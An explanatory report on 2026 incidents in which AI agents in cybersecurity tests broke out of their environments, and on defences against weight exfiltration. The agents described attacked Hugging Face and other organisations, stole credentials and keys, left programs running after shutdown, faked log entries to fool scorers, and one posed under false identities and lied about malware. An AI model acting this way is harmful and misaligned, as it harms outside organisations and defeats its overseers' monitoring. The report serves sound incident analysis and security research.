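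Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

The attack began as an attempt to cheat. Within hours of founding the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that most were more interested in how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained the flags, so they could have submitted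 their calculated flags days earlier and received full marks.

The message board allowed work to continue after the agent that started it had finished. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget joined. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to the new agent, which went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Some agents also set up small programs that reported to the board after the agents had stopped running.

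The attack on Hugging Face continued after many of the agents, including its main organisers, stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but don't know which. Activity directed at Hugging Face then fell considerably, partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. But nearly a day later, the remaining agents used credentials that agents had collected before the stop to download Hugging Face's private source code.

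### Hugging Face's response on 13 July

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, removed the agents' footholds, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also had Modal lock the agents out of the customer's application. Some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One considered making a new credential, found that it no longer had the necessary access, and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that the route no longer worked.

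Hugging Face had ended the agents' access to its systems, but it could not stop the agents because it did not know whose they were. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had not identified the model behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still running and had turned back to OpenAI's internal network.

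### Access regained from leftover files

On 13 July the agents had exploited another previously unknown flaw to steal the package service's signing key. A service uses a signing key to mark the credentials it issues as genuine. Anyone with a copy can make credentials the service will accept until somebody replaces the key, so deleting unauthorised accounts is not enough to keep an intruder out. At least one copy went to a site outside OpenAI.

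On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test found what the earlier agents had left in the package service, including the encrypted key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for making credentials. These were in a part of the service that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The new agents used them to become administrators again.

Unlike the implants in Cisco firewalls, these leftovers did not have to keep running between 13 and 19 July. If OpenAI had stopped every agent that used the first research model on 13 July but left the files and the key in place, the second model's agents could have regained access in the same way. Those agents needed only permission to read the files, not any training on the message board.

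OpenAI says the second model belonged to the same family as Astra, its next planned release, but received different training in the later stages. In July, OpenAI had said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. That still seems to be true, but it does not mean that only one unusual prototype could behave this way.

The agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster that supported the sandboxes. They obtained credentials for the cloud service that stored OpenAI's secrets and read 956 of those secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They then changed the boundary that was supposed to contain them by creating new entry points, which may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet.

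A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI still didn't connect the activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

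In July, the news site The Decoder found it striking that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. According to the timeline OpenAI later published, the first message came ten weeks before OpenAI realised this.

### What stopping the models achieved

The agents had operated on computers belonging to at least four companies, but the models that chose their actions ran on OpenAI's machines. Once OpenAI stopped the models, they could send no more commands to any of those computers. OpenAI's report describes no copy of either model running elsewhere, and no person wanted the operation to continue, so, unlike Emotet, the operation had nobody left to rebuild it.

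The last agent action in OpenAI's list of key events was at 17:34 on 19 July, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. The later entries describe the responders' actions. The list is selective, so it doesn't rule out later agent actions, but it is what one would expect if the shutdown worked.

An earlier shutdown would have prevented more. On 11 July agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public page for new commands every few seconds. If OpenAI had stopped all the runs that evening, the program would have kept checking a page that no agent was updating, much as machines infected with Conficker did after the takedown. The agents also could not have used the credentials they had just collected.

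But Hugging Face would still have had to replace those credentials, because agents had copied them to the message board and to outside accounts. OpenAI found two of the credentials on 20 July, but they were harmless because Hugging Face had replaced them a week earlier.

### The clean-up

Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI then rebuilt the compromised cluster, along with its database and storage. It first blocked all outgoing connections from the sandboxes and later removed the package service from that environment, which closed the permitted connection that had survived the 5 July rebuild.

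| What remained | Where it was | What removed or disabled it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 administrator accounts | OpenAI's package service | OpenAI deleted them |
| 311 repositories with messages | OpenAI's package service | OpenAI disabled them |
| Signing key and code for making credentials | The package service's cache and, for the key, an outside site | OpenAI cut the sandboxes off from the service, then removed it from their environment |
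| Agents' programs on 41 workers | Hugging Face | Hugging Face removed them and rebuilt compromised servers |
| Stolen Hugging Face credentials | Message board and outside accounts | Hugging Face revoked and replaced them |
| Control of a customer's application | Modal | Modal locked the agents out at Hugging Face's request |
| Stored files and stolen data | Organization 1 account | OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove them |
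| Copies of private datasets and source code | Several places, including OpenAI's own machines | Someone must find and delete each copy |
| Research model's weights | OpenAI's storage | OpenAI moved them to restricted storage |

Some of what the agents left behind never took effect. On 9 July, agents replaced a trusted piece of software in the package service's cache with their own version, which would have run when another system requested it. OpenAI found no evidence that any system did. At Hugging Face, agents proposed a change to a private code repository, but somebody closed the proposal before it became part of the company's software. Either change could still have taken effect after the agents stopped.

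OpenAI also had to find traces of the agents' activity at companies that had no part in the tests. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) reported that during the Hugging Face attack, agents had entered four accounts on four other services, all using credentials that were already public. The agents used one account as a relay and storage area and another to store data, and only read the contents of the remaining two. OpenAI mentioned a few more accounts from other tests and said it would keep notifying the services' owners.

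The models took longer to shut down than the runs. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was off and its weights locked down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of other models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint, a version of the weights saved during training, that was still in light use. OpenAI owned all the computers involved and had strong reason to look carefully, yet it missed one of its own copies for six days. Searching for copies on other people's computers would be much harder.

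Stopping the derived models was a sensible precaution, because they could have inherited whatever the research model learned from the message board. OpenAI says it is also training newer models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, but it has not reported whether any model it kept still tends to trust them.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI responded by shutting down the container service it used for training, which ran the agents' sandboxes, and pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

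### What the independent investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues provide strong evidence about the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July but almost none about the clean-up. OpenAI set the official period of their investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week. The investigation did not cover the training runs in May, the events of 19 July or the measures OpenAI took afterwards. OpenAI's own report is the main evidence for what happened inside the company at those times. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike as an adviser.

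The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. That model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed.

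The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. To fool the scorer they believed existed, they developed ways to make the record show one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found false entries of this kind in about 7% of the records. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators say they could have missed subtler false entries. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but they are hard to reconcile without more detail.

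Eradication also depends on such records. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, partly from logs the agents had left on the Modal application. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted at length in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents rebuilt their tools whenever a temporary environment reset and switched channels when one stopped working. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents exchanged some files outside the package service. They believe these files were a small minority, and that their records cover the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main board. That coverage is enough to explain the attack, but the missing records could contain a forgotten credential.

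### How serious was it?

In July, OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", and in August a "warning shot". But in its technical report, it also called the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assigned goals. It said the safeguards in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In its later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

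Schneier (2026), a security expert, takes a harsher view in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. He writes that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that got out of control in 1988 and led to a criminal conviction. Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, whereas OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the sandbox, though it did let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

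Others worried about how much remained unknown. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University as saying that OpenAI should share far more so that people could learn from the incident. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the technology executive Dan Shipper reports concern among researchers inside the labs that the problem had lasted longer and spread further than they first thought. The dates OpenAI published later that month support the researchers' concern.

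Hugging Face considered the individual weaknesses familiar and thought a capable human attacker could have exploited them. But it found the volume of attempts new, with thousands of failures hiding the few that worked. The confirmed damage was modest. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with the tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

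The situation was more dangerous than the modest damage suggests. By 12 July the agents held credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messages, source code and cloud accounts, and neither company had yet acted to stop the attack. The agents did little with most of that access because they were looking for clues about a test. Agents with a different goal could have done far more harm before anyone stopped them.

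## AI tests that were believed to be isolated, or were left online

An operator who claims that nothing has left a system must show that the system was isolated from the start. In 2026, Anthropic left an internet connection open during some cybersecurity tests of its Claude models, though it believed the tests were isolated and told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. In seven test runs, the models used the connection to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic learned of this only because it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July.

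### The first search and what it found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents accounted for six of those runs, and the earliest dated from April.

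All six were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. In each, the model received a fictional scenario and a target machine, and had to break into the machine and find a flag. The prompts did not limit where the model could look. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

Anthropic considers the data theft by Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious of the three in its effects. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise, not realising its name matched a real web domain. In four runs, the model had trouble with its intended target, found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the live service's data. Anthropic added in a later, more detailed assessment that in the most aggressive run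 the model downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted an account. The model also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had created. Such accounts could make a real website look more like part of the exercise to the next model that finds it.

Claude Mythos 5 created the malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems. Security systems at PyPI, the Python software repository, removed it in just under an hour. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Removing the package from PyPI could not undo the leak.

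In the remaining incident, the test automatically switched off an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for it online, scanned about 9,000 hosts and compromised one company's application. It downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the compromised machine remotely. Eventually the model recognised that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything.

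### The case the first search missed

In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its first search had missed. It had used an AI agent for that search, partly so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. One of the missed runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

In one test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. The model then found a way online and entered an outside organisation's machine. It used a password stored there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to access and read one person's personal information. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

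No person or monitoring system ended any of the four incidents. The January model reached its text limit, Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing another package, Opus 4.7 stopped when the website no longer responded, and only the research model chose to stop.

The first search therefore found three of the four incidents now known. Its weakness was that it covered only runs that could have reached the internet. Such a search works only if someone knows which runs those are, and Anthropic was searching because it had been wrong about that.

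The second search avoided this assumption by covering about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as the first, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then read those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

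This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but it doesn't show that nothing else got out. Finding four known incidents again is a weak test of whether a search would find unknown ones, and the result doesn't rule out milder cases. An AI that reads transcripts can also be misled. When Anthropic ran a separate monitoring tool on the Mythos 5 transcript, the tool flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The same tool caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused. The second search also relied on a Claude model, so it may share some of this weakness, although it did find both incidents.

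Transcripts are also limited because they record only the commands an agent gave and the results that came back. A script on someone else's machine can keep acting after the transcript ends. Investigators would have to look for that activity on the victim's systems, and victims who haven't noticed anything have no reason to check.

Other testers have begun similar searches. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. Anthropic's first search had also found no such evidence for January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it, and that few developers could afford a search on this scale.

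### Tests with deliberate internet access

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models it tested internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, with the filters that developers use to block hacking switched off. The prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it did not specify what they could do on the open internet.

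In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project.

Willison reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows what the agent did. The agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of the exercise. It pressed for approval through fake identities, emailed both maintainers under invented names, and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

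AISI found no real-world harm from the activity, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

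That stopped the agents, but their accounts, messages and proposed code were on GitHub, which AISI does not control. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove this material and notify the users the agents had contacted. One agent had posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents had already found and used them.

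OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub credential that another developer's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left in public. Switching off the agent that left it would not have prevented this. GPT-5.6 Sol also exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The server ran inside AISI's test environment, so AISI could shut down the machine it depended on. The setup never worked, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

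### Breached, missing and open boundaries

News reports often grouped these incidents with OpenAI's, but the boundary failed differently in each. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In Irregular's tests, everyone at Anthropic thought there was a barrier, but none existed. AISI had left the connection open on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also makes this distinction.

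The remedy depends on whether the agents broke a barrier, the barrier was missing, or the connection was deliberate. If agents can break a barrier, testers have to strengthen it or remove the agents' permitted connections. If the barrier is missing, testers don't need new technology, but they must check before the test that no machine inside can reach the outside. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, but Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside the exercise, and the research model went through the machines it had been told to attack. Disconnecting only the computer that ran the research model's commands would have left that route open. If the connection is deliberate, checking for it doesn't help, so testers have to limit which outside services the agent can use and watch what it does there.

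Irregular's mistake affected several developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from a few of its customers attacked the real domain with the fictional company's name. OpenAI learned on 29 July that its models had exploited a real website in this way and had operated it with credentials they found. In early August, Meta said that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" during a test, according to the Reuters journalists Pardesi, Sultan and Dey. Irregular told them the cause was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the victim's internal systems. These cases show that when developers share a supplier, one badly configured test can lead several developers' models to cause harm. Because the cases have a common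 cause, they are not independent evidence of how often boundaries fail.

It is also uncertain whether everyone involved believed the test environment was isolated. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration, and Irregular calls the internet access unintentional. But a source told Axios that the environment had internet access to make the results realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). If so, one side may have left a connection open on purpose while the other told its models there wasn't one.

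### Operational error or misbehaving models

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. Anthropic argued that the models had been told they were offline and could reasonably have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop.

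By September, Anthropic had come to attribute the models' behaviour partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, but it still thought that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. When researchers then replayed two points in the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to say that it might be real, but no less likely to go ahead. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package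 by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. After a small change to the test gave it a permitted way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. The January model had tried to abandon its task too, but its command didn't work.

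Outside critics emphasize different things. Willison found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", since the agents had open internet access and no filters. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher, told NPR that such incidents are preventable with "oversight and foresight" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*). Irregular argues that the website was so poorly protected that the incident reveals little about any particular model. IST treats the models' conduct as evidence of a loss of control. It stresses that Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that uploading the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, and then uploaded it anyway.

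The models could reach other organisations because a barrier was missing, but that does not explain why they kept going. AISI's tests support Anthropic's later view, because the same model also behaved recklessly for a different tester in a different environment. The tests are not conclusive, because both testers had told the model to hack something and some of AISI's prompts wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution. Nearly all the evidence about the models' reasoning comes from Anthropic's own experiments. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

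### Why these counts give no general rate

Anthropic's first search found an incident in about one run in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in about one run in 12, and in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The overall rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, mostly because the two organisations were counting different things. Anthropic's total includes every run that it thought could have reached the internet, whether or not the model found a way out, while all of AISI's agents had an internet connection from the start.

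Both samples come from tests in which people had asked a model to attack something and had switched off its usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so shorter tests would probably have shown fewer. The runs were also not independent. Four of Anthropic's six were repeats of one exercise against the same company, and some of AISI's agents used what earlier agents had left on GitHub. The public knows only about incidents at developers and testers that searched their records and published what they found.

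Anthropic later built simulated exercises to compare its models under similar conditions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. This suggests that the newer models are less reckless. Anthropic warns against treating the percentages as rates for real use, because the AI system that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

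## What isolation can guarantee for model weights

In Anthropic's and AISI's tests, agents harmed or endangered other organisations with short commands and small files. The weights of a large model are far bigger, so moving them takes time. This is why isolation can protect weights better than it can protect almost anything else an AI developer owns.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, gives the weights' large size as one reason to focus on protecting them. It adds that most people who work with a model never need to read the whole weight file, so a developer can let them use the model through an interface that resists copying. The model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, is harder to guard because more people need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to remember.

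### How long weights take to leave

The transfer time is the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bits that store each one, divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up four trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes. A thief might accept a less precise copy, so the table also includes times for one bit per parameter. The last column gives the time for a 256-bit encryption key.

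| Speed | Weights at 4 bits (500 GB) | Weights at 1 bit (125 GB) | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bit/s | 127 years | 32 years | A quarter of a second |
| 10 million bit/s | 4.6 days | 28 hours | 26 millionths of a second |
| 1 billion bit/s | 67 minutes | 17 minutes | Under a millionth of a second |

At 1,000 bits per second, the weights would be obsolete decades before they finished transferring, but the key would be copied out before anyone could react. On a gigabit connection, responders would have about an hour to stop the transfer of the weights.

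Size therefore protects weights only if the whole site's combined connection is slow. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, which could finish before anyone intervened. It distinguishes this from leaks that take days or weeks, which give responders a chance to act, and from leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. A defender would like to make any theft that slow.

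### Limiting what a working system can send

An air gap blocks every network transfer, but customers can't use a model that sits behind one. Developers could instead set an outbound limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected area per second or per day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit applies to a spy, a dishonest employee and the model itself, and it works even if nobody notices the theft.

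If a developer wants the theft of the 500-gigabyte model to take at least a year, the limit must be about 127,000 bits per second, or 1.4 gigabytes a day. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An uncompressed token takes up to about 17 bits, so the limit would let through some 7,600 tokens per second. In the 2026 paper, Rinberg and colleagues used a second language model to predict the text of real chatbot conversations, which let them compress the conversations to about a tenth of their uncompressed size without losing anything. With their method, the same limit would allow about 6.6 billion tokens a day.

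That would be plenty for a model that only a developer's researchers use, but a very popular model would need more. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens, across all its models. Even if its best model had produced only a tenth of that, the output would have been twice the limit.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) is the most detailed early case for such limits. Greenblatt expected the output of a developer's best model to stay within a few orders of magnitude of the model's size. If customers wanted far more text than that, he argued, the developer would do better to spend more on training and offer them a stronger model.

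Greenblatt proposed an inner data centre that holds the weights and an outer one that serves customers. The outer one runs a weaker model that the developer could accept losing. The inner one sends out only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions, and the outer one uses it to reconstruct the full answer. Prompts and the stronger model's intermediate reasoning never have to leave the inner data centre.

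He imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. If each token took 0.1 bits, all eight billion books would fit in 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. That figure was optimistic. A small experiment for the same article got below one bit per token, but according to the article, this approach is unlikely to get below 0.1 without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights.

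Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that output limits could cheaply stop all theft over the network, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He stressed that he was not a security expert. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered output limits incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and certain to severely harm legitimate use.

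Part of this disagreement may come from treating every outgoing bit as if a thief could use it. In the 2025 paper, Rinberg and colleagues studied how to reduce the usable share. They considered an attacker who controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in its answers. An uncompromised server picks the model's words by a known procedure, so a separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have produced those words. Small differences between machines still let the attacker hide some data, but in tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this was less than 0.5% of the information sent. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

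The check detects answers that differ from what the model would have written, so it gives no protection if the model itself has learned to reveal its weights. A limit on total volume still applies in that case.

Outbound limits also make emergency isolation more useful. Under the one-year limit, an intruder who goes unnoticed for a month has at most a twelfth of the file when the operator cuts the connection. Without a limit, a gigabit connection could have carried the whole file hundreds of times in that month.

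### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

RAND organised its advice around five security levels, defined by the attackers a system can probably resist:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals who make a moderate effort or have not singled out this target.
- **SL3:** cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the world's leading cyber powers.
- **SL5:** most of those powers' top-priority operations.

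For SL5, RAND wanted developers to keep weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, and to have rules that stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

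The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since tried to turn the highest level, SL5, into a specification. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because developers can't add them quickly.

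The draft describes one protected area inside another. The outer area is a network with no connection to the outside world, though it may link several sites through encrypted lines. All its equipment is in rooms that meet the shielding rules for intelligence facilities. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the machines that can read the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Experiments designed by an AI model run outside the enclave in restricted environments.

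Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how much data can leave. This limit is meant to hold even if attackers have defeated the other defences and nobody has noticed. Thiergart and colleagues say it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. Otherwise, the developer needs another method.

Anything too big for the limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across distant sites, because the sites need to exchange large amounts of data during training. It also means the hardware limit doesn't cover portable drives, which real attacks have usually used to cross air gaps. Encryption and guards reduce the danger, but the guarantee for these transfers depends on people and keys.

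The draft sets no figure for the outbound limit and leaves developers to calculate one from the model's size and the threats they expect. Its contributors haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a capable state. They are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Current chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, so suitable ones may not arrive in time.

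Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could try to copy itself out or sabotage research. They treat it as a kind of insider and say that defences against states largely overlap with defences against such a model. However, they acknowledge that this version "does not include mitigations specific to misaligned AI".

A hardware limit on outgoing data guards against weight theft in the same way whether a person or the model is sending the data. It does much less to contain the model's other actions. People outside the enclave will read the model's answers and run the code it writes, since they built the enclave to use the model. A harmful command can be as short as a useful answer, so a size limit that lets useful answers through can't keep harmful commands out.

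### What compression does to the guarantee

A limit set for the full file will be too generous if a thief can shrink the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model could be shrunk. Companies already compress models, often to a half or a quarter of their original size, to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and use computing power to repair it later. Brown and colleagues therefore compressed models much further, trained the compressed models for a while, and measured how much ability had returned.

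The main tests measured how a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The original model scored 56.5%. The repaired copy scored 54.9% at about 1.15 bits per parameter and 48.4% at 0.58 bits, which is still well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The repair used about a billion tokens of text, around 0.01% of the model's original training data.

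The score of a model with seven billion parameters fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this copy received only a twentieth as much repair training. Still, the good result at about one bit comes from a single small model.

Brown and colleagues summarise their results as compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss. The lower figure is slightly exaggerated, since going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is a factor of 14. The evidence for the upper figure is much weaker. They found that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to their original values even at 0.1 bits each, but they did not test whether the compressed model was still useful. They suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and if so, the largest models are at greater risk than these tests show.

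One estimate of how compression affects theft assumes a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The thief has already taken over the server, controls up to 200,000 customer accounts and hides data in a tenth of the model's output to those accounts. Theft through text alone would take about 16 years without compression, or about six months if the weights are compressed 32-fold. If the model also produces images, theft would take about four months without compression and about four days with it.

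Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. On that assumption, compression would also raise the chance that a thief using text alone finishes unnoticed from about 0.2% to about 83%.

These estimates depend heavily on guesses about the attacker, and Brown and colleagues call the detection rate highly situational. Compressing the weights 32 times also leaves only half a bit per parameter, and at that level even the small model had lost about eight points. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact figures. In these estimates, adding images to the output speeds up the theft more than compression does, so Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send images, sound and video to customers.

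A limit of 10 gigabytes still guarantees that nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, but those 10 gigabytes can hold 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each or 80 billion at one bit. If a developer set the limit so that theft would take a year at 4 bits per parameter, a thief who could compress the weights to one bit would need only three months. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 would cut the 200 days that Rinberg and colleagues calculated to less than two weeks.

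Compressing a model from 4 bits to one bit shrinks it only fourfold. Much of the headline figure comes from starting at 16 bits. Developers can therefore avoid some of the surprise by calculating their limits from the smallest version they know how to make and leaving a wide margin. They can't set a final limit because nobody has proved how small a useful copy can be.

The same study tested three defences that change the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made compression only 3% to 10% more costly. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, seemed promising until Brown and colleagues found a way around it.

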